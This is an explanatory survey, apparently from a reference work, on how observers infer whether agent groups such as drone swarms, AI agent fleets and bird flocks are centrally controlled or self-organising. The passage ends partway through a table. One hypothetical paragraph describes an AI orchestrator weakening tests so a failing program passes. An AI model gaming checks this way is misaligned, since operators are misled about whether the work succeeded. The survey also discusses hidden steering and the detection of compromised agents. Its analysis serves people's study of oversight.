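# Telling central control from self-organisation in large groups of autonomous agents

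## Central control, self-organisation and what an outside observer sees

Large groups of autonomous agents, such as birds, robots or computer programs, can coordinate in several ways. Someone may direct the members, or the members may follow a script they received beforehand, or respond only to each other and to their surroundings. Even without a director, they often act together so smoothly that they seem to have one. A group's *control architecture* is the arrangement that determines where in the group decisions are made and how they reach the members. The people who build a group know its architecture. An *outside observer*, who sees the group's actions but not its code, instructions or private messages, has to infer it. Biologists face this problem with flocks and herds, and engineers face it with robot swarms. It now also arises with *agent fleets*, in which one operator runs many AI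 agents at the same time.

Two kinds of drone display show why it is hard to tell central control from self-organisation by watching. On 3 February 2026 the Chinese company EHang Egret flew 22,580 drones over a park in Hefei from a single computer, a world record according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. Physicists in Budapest have flown flocks of 50 to 100 quadcopters in which each aircraft steered by its own position and by what its neighbours were doing, roughly as birds do. From the ground, both look like a mass of machines moving together without colliding. If a choreographer recorded the flock's paths and loaded them into a show, a spectator would have little evidence to tell the two apart until something went wrong, such as a gust of wind or a failed motor.

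The Budapest group expected flocks like its own to become the normal way to fly many drones. *Drone swarms* (Vásárhelyi, 2026) explains why that did not happen. Members of the group founded a company in 2015, but no customers came for large decentralised swarms. Those who did come wanted light shows, where firms compete to fly as many drones as possible, cheaply, along exactly choreographed paths. Central planning suits this work because a planner who can see the whole swarm can optimise all the paths together and repeat a flight exactly. The drones can be simple because they don't have to communicate with each other or make complicated decisions. Regulators also find it easier to certify one control program than thousands of interacting ones.

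In theory, decentralised swarms adapt quickly to local changes and have no single point of failure. In practice, Vásárhelyi reports, they are hard to scale up because interactions between neighbours can become chaotic, and every drone needs its own logic for emergencies. Operators are also uneasy about setting only the "what" of the mission and leaving the "how" to the drones. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measured comparison, and Vásárhelyi runs a firm that makes its living from drone shows. But Vásárhelyi also spent years building the decentralised swarms that lost out, which gives the concession some weight. The article makes the same claim for military swarms without giving an example.

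An observer who sees a very large drone swarm today therefore has reason to guess, even before it moves, that it is centrally planned. This guess is based on how large drone swarms are usually controlled, and it would be wrong for a flock of starlings.

### The main architectures

Vásárhelyi counts a system as centralised if a ground station either prepares the flight beforehand or adjusts it on the way. The two cases differ for an observer because only adjustment in flight depends on a working link to the ground station.

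Central control in the strict sense means that one decision-maker chooses the members' actions, or assigns their tasks, while the group is acting. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple case with language-model agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. An *orchestrator*, meaning an agent or program that hands out tasks to other agents, splits a job into parts, sends them to its workers, collects their findings and repeats the cycle for several rounds. The workers cannot communicate directly with one another.

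A hierarchy arranges decision-makers in layers. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) describes one for a neighbourhood power grid in which software agents manage wind turbines, solar panels and batteries. Each device has a local controller, and a controller above these covers the whole grid. A local controller that detects a compromised agent warns its neighbours and reports to the upper controller. The upper controller then sends out a new plan for which agents communicate with each other, and can give the compromised agent's task to another agent.

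Drone shows commonly follow a script loaded in advance, so the decisions are made before the drones take off. According to the documentation of Skybrush, the show software that Vásárhelyi's company develops, each drone follows its own stored trajectory, timed by a common clock. During the show, no ground station steers the drones by radio, and they exchange no information with each other.

Under decentralised control with communication, the members decide for themselves but send each other messages. In the swarms Vásárhelyi envisages, the operator supplies a few shared settings, such as the area of operation and a preferred speed, and the drones negotiate their flight plans among themselves in real time. The meaning of "decentralized" varies between papers. Kim and colleagues use it for systems in which every agent can communicate with every other, whereas Frost and Nieße use it only for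 controllers that do not communicate and call the communicating ones "distributed".

Self-organisation is group-level order that arises from members responding to each other and their surroundings, with no member directing the whole. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, describe a very simple example. Each robot drives forward at constant speed and has a sensor that detects only whether another robot is inside a cone in front of it. If so, the robot turns one way at its maximum rate; if not, it turns the other way. Under suitable conditions the robots settle into a rotating circle, although nothing in any robot's program describes a circle and no robot sends a message. Self-organisation concerns how the group's order arises, whereas decentralised control concerns where decisions are made. The two can overlap, since drones that negotiate their paths may also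 produce an order that none of them planned.

Real groups seldom fit just one of these descriptions. A scripted Skybrush show also allows live central control, because the operator can take immediate command of any drone. Vásárhelyi expects hybrids to work best in most practical systems, with local decisions for tasks such as last-minute collision avoidance and central control for as much of the rest as possible. Vega and Nowzari give the example of a sheepdog, which steers a flock whose members otherwise respond to each other. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the control is central, for which decisions and when, than whether a group is centralised.

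Published descriptions do not always make clear how a display is controlled. Ingenia's *How do drone displays work?* says that each drone shares data with its neighbours, which contradicts the Skybrush account, though the two may describe different systems. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* (2026) describes a still larger display, of 33,615 drones over Chengdu in May 2026, as an achievement of "distributed control", but does not say which decisions the drones made themselves.

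### Coordination, control and the origin of the plan

Talk of a "coordinated" group often conflates whether the members are coordinated at all, where the decisions arise, and where the plan came from. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, and a software project from early 2026 shows that their answers can differ. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports setting 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

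Members of a group can act alike without any coordination. Vega and Nowzari mention a charity race in Chicago in which more than 75,000 rubber ducks float down the river in what looks like a flock. The current that moves them is a *common cause*, a shared influence that makes agents act alike without contact or command. Carlini's agents also had a common cause when they began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. This happened because all sixteen agents ran the same model on the same problem, though an onlooker might have suspected an order from above. Carlini solved this by changing the test so that an existing compiler handled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled only the rest. Different agents then met different bugs.

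For the rest of the project, the agents coordinated without an orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, a "lock", into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software that held the shared code forced the later one to choose again. Agents usually took up the next most obvious problem. They thus divided the work among themselves, except that Carlini gave several of them standing roles, such as merging duplicate code or writing the documentation. This fleet is therefore another mixture of central control and self-organisation.

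The *origin of the plan* is a separate matter. The operator, another person, one agent, or the agents together may have first set the goal and the way to reach it. Here the plan was the operator's. Carlini specified a compiler written from scratch that could build the Linux kernel and support several types of processor, and he wrote the tests that measured progress. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in computing costs, the self-organising fleet had produced 100,000 lines of code that did most of what he specified. However, for an early step in starting Linux on some processors, the agents could not make their own code small enough and used an existing compiler instead.

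A centrally controlled fleet can also carry out a plan that no human gave it. Suppose an operator asks an orchestrator to make a failing program pass its tests. The orchestrator concludes that the quickest way is to weaken the tests, and assigns the work to twenty agents, which follow its instructions exactly. Control is fully central, but the plan did not come from a human. Proving that a fleet has a central controller therefore does not show that a person planned what it does. Nor is the absence of a controller evidence that the agents have escaped their operator's control. Vásárhelyi's division of a mission into "what" and "how" helps here because the two can have different origins. In this example, the operator set the goal and the orchestrator chose the method.

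### Three levels of access

How well an observer can answer these questions depends on what the observer has access to. At the lowest level, the observer sees only outward actions, such as the paths of drones or the posts, purchases and code changes of software agents. At the next level, the observer also sees the messages between members. The highest level adds full internal records, including the program code, the operator's instructions and logs of what each agent did and why. These records can supply *ground truth*, which is independent knowledge of the real architecture for checking an observer's guess.

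In Carlini's project, an observer would draw a different conclusion at each level. One who saw only the growing compiler would find that its sixteen contributors went for long stretches without taking up the same task, and might reasonably infer that a dispatcher was assigning the work. The lock files, which functioned as messages, would show that the agents claimed tasks for themselves. Only the instructions would show that a human had set the goal and assigned some of the roles.

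Even a complete record of a group's outward actions can be insufficient to identify its architecture. Vega and Nowzari imagine six dots travelling evenly round a circle. They could be points on one turning object, like the horses of a merry-go-round, or separate bodies carried along by an outside force. They could also be robots with the one-bit sensor, or robots running a program written to form a circle. This is an example of *observational equivalence*, in which different architectures produce exactly the same observed behaviour.

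An observer who tracks messages as well as actions may learn that a message passed without learning what was in it. Frost and Nieße tested how much this matters in a simulated neighbourhood grid where one compromised agent was sending false power values. They trained a neural network to flag abnormal behaviour and varied the data it received. No version of the detector worked reliably with only the sender and time of each message, even when delays and traffic volumes were added. Detection became satisfactory once the content of the messages was available. The result applies only by analogy to telling central control from self-organisation, because the study tested detection of a compromised agent in one simulated system.

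Kim and colleagues found that their orchestrated teams needed 285 per cent more communication than a single agent, and their teams of debating equals needed 263 per cent more. An observer who measured only the volume of traffic could hardly tell the two kinds of team apart.

Outsiders rarely get full records, so cases where they can compare an outside account with an inside one are especially valuable. One example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

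### A kind of system, or a way of describing one

Researchers disagree about whether self-organisation is something an observer can discover in a group or a way of describing the group. The usual working definition suggests that an observer can discover it. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues, 2020) applies the term where an observer perceives a pattern in a system of many components and no central authority, inside or outside the system, imposes that pattern. Yet Carlos Gershenson, a computer scientist, has argued for two decades that self-organisation is part of the observer's description. *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* (Gershenson and Heylighen, 2003) calls it "a way of observing systems, not an absolute class of systems".

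Their argument starts from entropy, a common measure of disorder. If a system is in state *s* with probability *P(s)*, its entropy is *H* = −Σ *P(s)* log₂ *P(s)*, which is highest when all states are equally likely. For example, the probabilities of four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, might change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy then rises from about 1.72 to 1.97, so the system becomes less ordered. If an observer instead groups the states into A (a1 and a2) and B (b1 and b2), their probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6. Entropy falls from 1 to about 0.97, so by this description the same change makes the system more ordered. Similarly, when scattered, motionless agents in a swarm gather, their positions become more ordered while their velocities, which were all zero, become less ordered. Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, concludes that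 the sensible question is when it is useful to describe a system as self-organising.

Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger took the opposite side in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* (2004) and proposed a test that anyone could apply to data. They measure a system's complexity by how much information about its past is needed to predict its future as well as possible. A system has organised itself if its complexity grows over time and at least some of that growth does not come from outside. They tried the measure on grids of cells that change colour according to the colours around them. Patterns with spiral waves scored higher than turbulent ones, and static blocks of colour scored lowest, which is how most people would rank them by eye.

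The dispute is mainly about the word "organised", and it affects the outside observer's task less than it might seem to. Whether a ground station is sending commands to a drone does not depend on how anyone groups the drone's states. Gershenson's own contrast between self-organising systems and centralised ones, where one or a few elements control the rest, relies on such facts. However, the entropy argument does require observers to state which variables they are tracking and whether they count the operator as part of the system.

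Shalizi and colleagues applied their measure to isolated grids, so nobody outside could have supplied the order. They concede that if a system receives structured input, such as a stream of instructions, they cannot say how much of the growth in complexity the input caused. The measure therefore cannot separate self-organisation from control through such input. In Shalizi's online notebook *Self-Organization* (1997), last updated in April 2025, this is still an open problem: "how to tell self-organization from being organized by something else".

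## What behaviour alone can settle in theory

An observer who sees only agents' behaviour cannot always tell self-organisation from central control, as an example with two agents shows. In each round, agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and the observer records their choices. Suppose that a hidden centre tosses a fair coin and broadcasts the result, and that each agent independently obeys with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The agents agree when both obey or both disobey, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Now suppose instead that there is no centre. A tosses its own fair coin, and B copies A with probability 0.82 and otherwise does the opposite. The agents again agree with probability 0.82.

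The two architectures match in more than their rate of agreement. Under both, the pairs 00 and 11 each have probability 0.41, the pairs 01 and 10 each have probability 0.09, and each round is independent of the others. Any record of the choices, however long, therefore has the same probability under the broadcast as under copying. This is strict observational equivalence, and it means that no statistical method can separate the two if the observer sees only the choices and not their timing.

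An *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of a group to see how the rest respond, can distinguish the two architectures. Suppose the observer forces A to choose 1. Under the broadcast, B still chooses 1 half the time, because the centre's coin does not depend on A. Under copying, B chooses 1 in 82 per cent of rounds. About twenty forced rounds would on average give evidence of 100 to 1 for the real architecture, while even a million rounds of watching would give none. If B stays at 50 per cent, however, B might be the leader and A the copier, so the observer has to force B as well.

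For almost all causal models, data from watching do not determine what would happen under intervention. This is how *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the same theorem and constructs similar pairs of models for an agent making a series of decisions.

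### What a third agent adds

With a third agent, C, the two architectures come apart even for an observer who only watches. Under the broadcast, C obeys the centre's bit with probability 0.9 like the others, so every pair agrees 82 per cent of the time. In a copying chain, B copies A and C copies B, each with probability 0.82. The two ends then agree if both copies are faithful or both are reversed, which has probability 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70 per cent. The full patterns differ as well:

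| Pattern in one round | Broadcast | Copying chain |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Only A differs | 9.0% | 14.8% |
| Only B differs | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Only C differs | 9.0% | 14.8% |

Errors build up along a chain, whereas under a broadcast each agent is one step from the source. In the chain, C has no information about A except through B, so A and C are statistically independent among rounds in which B chose 1. Under the broadcast, they remain correlated even in those rounds, because B's choice is only a noisy sign of the bit that all three received.

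The observer has still not ruled out a leader. Suppose B tosses the coin and both A and C copy it with probability 0.82. The percentages are then the same as for the chain. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, worked out when this happens. They draw a causal model as a graph with no loops and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Two such graphs can produce the same probability distributions if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. The chain from A to B to C, its reverse, and the graph with B as the source all link A to B and B to C, and none has two arrows meeting at the same variable.

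If A and C both influence B, two arrows meet at B. A and C are then independent overall but become correlated once the observer looks only at rounds in which B made a given choice. The observer can therefore tell that B combines two separate influences. But Verma and Pearl also allow for hidden variables, in which case the link between A and B might come from an unseen influence on both.

A hidden centre could also imitate the chain. It would toss a coin for A's choice, reverse the result with probability 0.18 to get B's, and reverse B's with probability 0.18 to get C's. It would send each agent its choice as a private order, which the agent would always obey. Observing the third agent therefore doesn't rule out central control in general, only a simple centre that sends everyone the same bit and has equally unreliable followers.

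### What a centre can imitate

A centre can imitate far more than a chain. In any decentralised group, each member chooses its actions by some rule from what it has seen and heard so far. A centre that knows these rules and receives everything the members see and hear can apply each member's rule and send that member the resulting order, choosing at random wherever the rule does. If the orders arrive before the members must act, and the members obey, the group does exactly what it would have done without a centre. The centre reproduces the members' mistakes too, and by holding orders back it can reproduce each *lag*, the delay between one member's action and the matching action of another.

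Experiments on the members do not reveal such a centre. When an experimenter forces A to choose 1, a centre that is watching can order B to choose 1 in 82 per cent of cases. Forcing A's choice therefore distinguishes copying from a broadcast that ignores what A does, but not from orders sent by a centre that sees A. To tell copying from such orders, the experimenter has to interfere with the centre's links. If B can still see A but stops following A when the link to the centre fails, the influence ran through the centre.

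The conditions for this kind of control are demanding. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, give two settings in which a single planner can choose everyone's actions: the agents communicate freely over a reliable network with no delay, or each agent can observe the whole system. They add that such planning scales poorly and is vulnerable to communication failures. Their own model covers groups that move in and out of these conditions, such as aircraft and boats evacuating patients while communications are disrupted. Agents act on a joint policy while in contact and on their own otherwise, so at any moment some may be under joint control while others are not. An observer who averaged over the whole operation would mix the two kinds of control, and one who experimented during an outage would learn little about how the group was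 controlled in the hours before it.

With equally good links, a self-organised group can also imitate a centrally controlled one. If all members instantly pass everything they see to all the others, each can calculate what a centre would have ordered and do it. *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate* (2019) treats this as a design problem, in which the designer starts with a central policy and looks for two rules for each agent, one for what to broadcast and one for how to act, that make the group's actions match the policy exactly. The two architectures therefore differ in what they can do only when the members' own links are slower or carry less than the centre's.

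Suppose ten agents stand in a line and each can pass news only to the next, which takes one time step. News of an unexpected event at the first agent then takes nine steps to reach the tenth. A centre with a radio link to every agent could hear of the event in one step and send an order in the next, so the tenth agent could respond after two steps. With only neighbour-to-neighbour links, the tenth agent could respond correctly that soon only by luck.

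*The Shape of Reactive Coordination Tasks* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2013) gives the exact rule for networks in which agents share a clock and every link has a known maximum delay. An agent can have information about a spontaneous event elsewhere only if a chain of messages could have carried it to that agent, where silence also counts as a message. If messages take at most five steps to cross a link and nothing arrives in that time, the receiver learns that the sender sent nothing. For example, if a sentry reports "all well" every minute and its companions flee when the reports stop, an observer who looks for a message just before the flight will not find one.

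A response that arrives sooner than the members' known links could carry it is thus evidence of a faster channel, but that channel need not lead to a centre. The first and tenth agents might have a direct link that the observer does not know about, or the tenth might have seen the event directly. A slow response establishes even less, because either a chain of neighbours or a centre that delays its orders could produce it.

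Agents can act at the same instant without central control. Ben-Zvi and Moses show that when agents are guaranteed to respond together to an unexpected event, they must have common knowledge of it, meaning that all know of it, all know that all know, and so on without end. Agents without clocks or limits on message delay cannot reach that state, but agents with both often can. If a message sent at step 0 is sure to reach everyone by step 5, the agents can agree in advance to act at step 6. They then act together, although later than the fastest of them could have acted.

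### Scripts, shared seeds and surprises

Agents that prepare together need no messages until something unexpected happens. In *Coordination Capacity*, Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009) consider agents that cannot communicate but share a source of randomness, such as a time stamp that each feeds into the same random-number generator. These agents can produce any joint pattern of behaviour. In the example with A and B, both could calculate the same sequence of coin tosses from the date and agree 82 per cent of the time, or always, with no centre, no copying and no lag.

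This changes when something outside the group fixes one agent's action. Without communication, B's choices are then independent of A's. For B's choices to depend on A's to a given degree, A must send B information at a rate at least equal to the mutual information between their actions, which is the average number of bits that one action reveals about the other. For 82 per cent agreement on a fair coin, this is about 0.32 bits per round, averaged over a long series of rounds. If an experimenter sets A's choices by fair coin flips and B still matches them 82 per cent of the time, at least that much information is reaching B by some route.

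It matters whether the agents could have foreseen the event. *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2012) defines spontaneous events as those the agents cannot foretell, such as a power cut or a command typed by a user. A script can include instructions for foreseen trouble, so a drone that loses a motor may land by a prepared routine. But a script cannot let an agent respond to a random event that the agent neither sees nor hears about. The gust of wind and the failed motor in the opening drone-display example are therefore useful to an observer mainly because they show how *distant* drones react.

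### The common-cause problem

Most of the difficulty so far arises because two events can be correlated without either causing the other. If two lamps in a room go out together, people suspect a blown fuse before they suspect that both bulbs failed by chance. Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause* quotes this example from Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who developed it into a principle. According to his principle, if events A and B occur together more often than chance would produce, so that P(A and B) > P(A)P(B), then either one causes the other or both have an earlier common cause, C. Such a cause makes each event more likely and also "screens off" one from the other, so that P(A and B | C) = P(A | C)P(B | C), and likewise when C is absent. The broadcast bit is a common cause of this kind, because once the observer knows the bit, A's choice gives no further information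 about B's.

A command and a shared circumstance play the same role in this scheme. The numbers could stay the same if the centre's coin were replaced with a traffic light, a price that both agents watch, or a habit they share as copies of one model. Proving a common cause would therefore not prove central control. One difference is that a controller may react to the group. In the rubber-duck race, the river flows on when someone moves a duck, while a controller watching the race might correct the duck's course. But a centre that broadcasts without watching would not react either, so the lack of a reaction does not rule out central control.

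Screening off can mislead in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) points out that if two events share two separate causes, accounting for one leaves them correlated through the other. So an observer who has allowed for the news that all agents read, and still finds them acting alike, cannot conclude that they are in contact. A variable can also pass Reichenbach's test without being the whole explanation. According to *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause*, his definition as it stands does not distinguish a common cause from direct influence of one event on the other.

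Two things can be correlated without being causally connected. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this example from the philosopher Elliott Sober and explains that successive years are not independent samples, so the usual inference from a correlation in the data to a correlation in the underlying probabilities fails. Likewise, if the activity of two agents has been growing for unrelated reasons, the correlation between them does not show a causal connection.

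The encyclopedia also describes a mathematical result that any ordinary probability model can be extended to include a common cause for every correlation in the original. Correlations alone can therefore never rule out an unseen cause, so a hidden centre should not be treated as an explanation of last resort. A claim about a hidden controller becomes testable only when it also specifies details such as where the controller is, what it can see and how quickly its orders arrive.

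### Weighing the evidence

Because behaviour seldom excludes an architecture outright, the practical question is how far a record should shift an observer's beliefs. For two rival hypotheses, central control and self-organisation, and a record of behaviour D, Bayes' rule gives

P(central | D) / P(self-organised | D) = [P(central) / P(self-organised)] × [P(D | central) / P(D | self-organised)].

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which describe what the observer believed before seeing the record. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is with central control than without it.

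Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe illustrates the rule, with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On one night in ten, the restaurant where the two leading actors eat serves tainted food. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on other nights. Both fall ill with probability 0.64 after tainted food and 0.01 otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 64. The prior odds of tainted food are 1 to 9, so the odds after both fall ill are 64 to 9, a probability of about 0.88. Two sick actors are therefore strong evidence of tainted food, but on about one such night in eight the food was not tainted.

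When two architectures are observationally equivalent, the likelihood ratio is 1, and watching them does not change the observer's beliefs. The guess that a very large drone swarm is centrally planned, and a flock of starlings is not, rests on such prior beliefs. Where the architectures do differ, evidence accumulates round by round. In the three-agent example, a round in which only B differs favours the broadcast over the chain by 2.8 to 1, while a round in which only A differs favours the chain by 1.6 to 1. On average, about 75 rounds give evidence of 100 to 1. An observer who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a broadcast would still think it unlikely after evidence of 100 to 1 in its favour.

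"Central control" also covers many possible centres, and the observer has to average over them. Suppose the observer assigns 5 per cent of their prior belief in central control to centres that would imitate the chain perfectly. The record is then at least 0.05 times as probable under central control as under the chain, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the chain can never exceed 20 to 1, however long the observer watches.

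Limits on communication affect how likely the observed behaviour is under each hypothesis. Suppose that on ten occasions a random signal tells the first agent in the line of ten to turn left or right, and each time the tenth agent turns the same way within two steps. If information can pass only from neighbour to neighbour, the signal cannot reach the tenth agent in time, so the ten matches are luck, with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If a centre relays the signal and the tenth agent obeys with probability 0.9, the probability of ten matches is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The likelihood ratio is about 357 to 1 in favour of a centre.

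That figure assumes the observer is certain about the links. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the members have a fast link of their own that works equally well, the ratio falls to about 78 to 1, and no number of further trials can raise it above 100 to 1. The observer would learn more by examining the radio equipment than by running more trials.

### An ordinary-looking member that steers the rest

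One member may steer a group in which every other member follows only its neighbours. Han, Li and Guo (2010), in *Soft Control on Collective Behavior of a Group of Autonomous Agents*, proved that this is possible in a standard model of flocking. In the model, all birds fly at the same speed, and at each step every bird turns to the average heading of the birds within a fixed distance, itself included. The researchers added one bird that they controlled. They called it a "shill", after the trickster's accomplice who poses as a customer, and avoided the word "leader" because the other birds respond to it as they would to any other bird.

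At each step, the shill moves to the position of the bird whose heading is furthest from the target and takes a heading somewhat closer to the target than that bird's. This turns the bird and its neighbours slightly towards the target. Always taking the target heading would sometimes fail, because a shill facing directly against a group of aligned birds does not turn them. Once even the furthest heading is close enough to the target, the shill takes the target heading itself. The whole flock converges on the target heading for any number of birds, any starting positions and any starting headings within a half-circle.

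An observer who studied the ordinary birds would find that every one obeys the averaging rule, and could reasonably call the flock self-organised. The shill's influence at any one step can be tiny. If a hundred birds are flying in one direction and the shill is flying at right angles to them, they turn by about 0.6 degrees in one step. Removing the shill may not expose it either, because averaging keeps an aligned flock aligned. The removal makes a difference only if the flock is still turning or someone disturbs it afterwards.

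However, the proof gives the shill powers that could reveal it. The shill knows the position and heading of every bird and can jump to any place in a single step, and the model has no noise. An observer could turn one bird far from the others and see whether a distant member reacts before the effect could have reached it through neighbours. Han and colleagues mention a shill that must fly like the other birds and can choose only its heading, which would be harder to spot, but their theorem does not cover it.

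Such a flock also mixes central control with self-organisation. The shill's controller chooses the flock's direction during flight, while each bird still turns by its own rule. A test of individual movements alone will miss the central control.

### Whether a shared rule is central control

If all members follow the same rule, one might argue that the rule itself is the controller. Kühnlenz and Nardelli (2015) report this objection in *Dynamics of Complex Systems Built as Coupled Physical, Communication and Decision Layers*, citing the economist Geoffrey Hodgson. They also report the questions that follow from it, which are where the rules come from, whether they evolve, and whether they change slowly enough to be taken as given.

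Control theory offers some support. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) observes that even in a decentralised system the planning is centralised, because someone chooses every controller's strategy before the system starts. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) go further in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. They study controllers that each have some private information and some that all of them share, and prove that choosing the best strategies for these controllers is equivalent to choosing the best strategy for a hypothetical coordinator. This coordinator sees only the shared information and sends each controller a "prescription", a table of what to do for each private observation.

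The coordinator's purpose is to make calculation easier. In an example with two controllers and yes-or-no variables, a search through all pairs of strategies checks 256 possibilities, while the coordinator's version checks 32. Nobody has to build the coordinator, because each controller knows the shared information and the agreed strategy and can work out its own prescription from them. The theorem therefore shows that one can describe such a group as if it had a centre, even if no part of the group is choosing the others' actions.

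The objection confuses where the plan came from with what controls the group while it acts. A fixed rule cannot take in new information, so when something happens that its author did not foresee, only the members can notice it and pass it on, subject to all the limits on their communication. A live controller can gather the information and change the orders. An observer can sometimes see this difference in how the group responds to an unforeseen event.

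A rule can also produce order that it does not specify, as with the one-bit robots that settle into a circle. Gershenson, in *Self-organizing Traffic Control*, simulated cars that counted their neighbours on each side of the road and steered towards the emptier side. They formed two lanes, although the program did not define any. The simulations also show that behaviour can be a poor guide to the rule behind it. With 40 cars on a 100-metre stretch, five different strategies produced much the same average speed, because the need to avoid collisions largely determined how the cars moved.

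The objection is stronger when someone can change the rule for everyone while the group is at work, since each change then functions as an order. Suppose an operator rewrites a fleet's common instructions once a month. A year-long record would show central control, because the fleet's behaviour would follow the operator's decisions, but a record of a single afternoon would show only agents responding to each other.

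## Field studies of animal groups

To judge from timing whether a group has a controller, an observer needs to know how fast its members can react and what they can sense. Biologists can measure both in animals. Over the past century, those studying flocks have moved from guessing about leaders to measuring which animal responds to which.

The English bird-watcher Edmund Selous kept notes on flocks for some 30 years. Lebar Bajec and Heppner (2009), in *Organized flight in birds*, recount that by 1931 he was convinced that whole flocks sometimes rose or turned at the same moment, as far as the unaided eye could tell. He saw only two possible explanations: either every bird noticed the same disturbance, such as a predator, or the birds communicated by "thought transference". Because he sometimes saw no disturbance, he was left with thought transference. He called the idea of appointed leaders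 "well-nigh unthinkable" (quoted in Hayes, 2011, *Flights of Fancy*). Selous had therefore considered a common cause and central control, but he had no idea how birds might produce such order by responding to their neighbours.

Other observers also thought that flocks turned too quickly for birds to be reacting to one another. In 1943 Gerard drove alongside about 100 birds at 35 miles per hour and judged that they all turned within 5 milliseconds of each other, less than the 100 milliseconds he estimated a bird needs to react. As late as 1974, Heppner and a colleague suggested that a leader might control the flock through an electromagnetic field.

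In the 1980s, computer models showed that local rules can produce a flock without a leader or telepathy. In the best known model, by the computer animator Craig Reynolds, simulated birds avoid collisions, match their neighbours' velocity and stay close to them. Measurements of real birds were needed to find out whether they use such rules.

### How a turn spreads

If every bird in a flock receives the same signal at once, all of them should start to turn after about one reaction time, wherever they are. Birds in a tree react to a gunshot with this timing. If a few birds start the turn and the others respond to what they see, birds further from those few should turn later.

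Potts (1984), in *The chorus-line hypothesis of manoeuvre coordination in avian flocks*, looked for this difference in film of dunlin, small wading birds. He found that a single bird can start a manoeuvre, which then spreads through the flock in a wave. The wave begins slowly but reaches average speeds three times higher than it could if each bird reacted only to its immediate neighbours. According to Lebar Bajec and Heppner, it passed from one bird to the next within 14 milliseconds in some cases.

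Potts proposed that dunlin further away see the wave coming and time their own turn to coincide with its arrival, as dancers do in a chorus line. An observer who wrongly assumed that the birds respond only to their nearest neighbours would have to conclude from their reaction times that the flock had a faster way to pass signals, and might suspect a hidden controller.

Dunlin are coloured differently above and below, so a turning flock seems to flash. Heppner suggested in 1997 that the wave might be an illusion, seen by an observer nearer to one edge of the flock when the birds are turning almost together. To rule this out, researchers needed the position of every bird in three dimensions.

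Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2013), in *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings*, obtained such positions for 12 flocks, each making one turn. Three cameras took 170 pictures a second, or about one every 6 milliseconds. A bird's sideways acceleration peaks as it turns, so the researchers found the delay between two birds by shifting one bird's acceleration curve in time until it best matched the other's. They also checked that the delays were consistent, and on average they were. For example, if one bird turns 20 milliseconds before a second, and the second turns 15 milliseconds before a third, the first should turn 35 milliseconds before the third.

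The researchers then ranked the birds by when they turned. If a turn starts everywhere at once, many birds share the earliest times. If it starts at one point and spreads at constant speed in all directions, the number of birds that have turned grows roughly with the cube of time. The starlings' turns began with very few birds. The first five to turn were close together, and they were no farther apart in larger flocks.

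From there the turn spread at a constant speed of 10 to 20 metres per second, depending on the flock, and hardly weakened. At 15 metres per second, a bird 30 metres from the start begins to turn two seconds after the first bird. If neighbours fly a metre apart, the turn takes 50 to 100 milliseconds to pass from one to the next, which is compatible with the 70 milliseconds that Lebar Bajec and Heppner cite for a starling's startle reaction. The speed of the turn in these flocks can therefore be explained without a hidden channel.

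The results are strong evidence against a signal that reaches every starling at once, but they provide less evidence about why the first birds turned. A falcon might have startled them, for example. A later study by the same group, *Emergence of collective changes in travel direction of starling flocks* (2014), therefore concentrated on turns with no visible change in the surroundings, and these also started locally.

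At least two sets of local rules can produce the same kind of wave, so the exact rule each bird follows also can't be identified from the wave alone. In the standard models, where birds simply align with their neighbours, the distance a turn has travelled grows only with the square root of time, and the turn fades. Attanasi and colleagues proposed a different theory, in which a bird resists sudden changes in how sharply it is turning. This theory predicts that turns spread at a constant speed, which is higher in better aligned flocks, and their data matched the prediction. But *Collective Turns in Spinless Flocks* (2025) reports that turns also spread at constant speed, and faster in better aligned groups, in simulations of 500 individuals based on another model.

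### Lag analysis in pigeons

A wave shows where a turn began, but not whether the same birds usually begin it. For this, researchers compare the headings of each pair of birds over a whole flight. Suppose that A and B fly together and a device records their headings, in degrees, every 0.2 seconds:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
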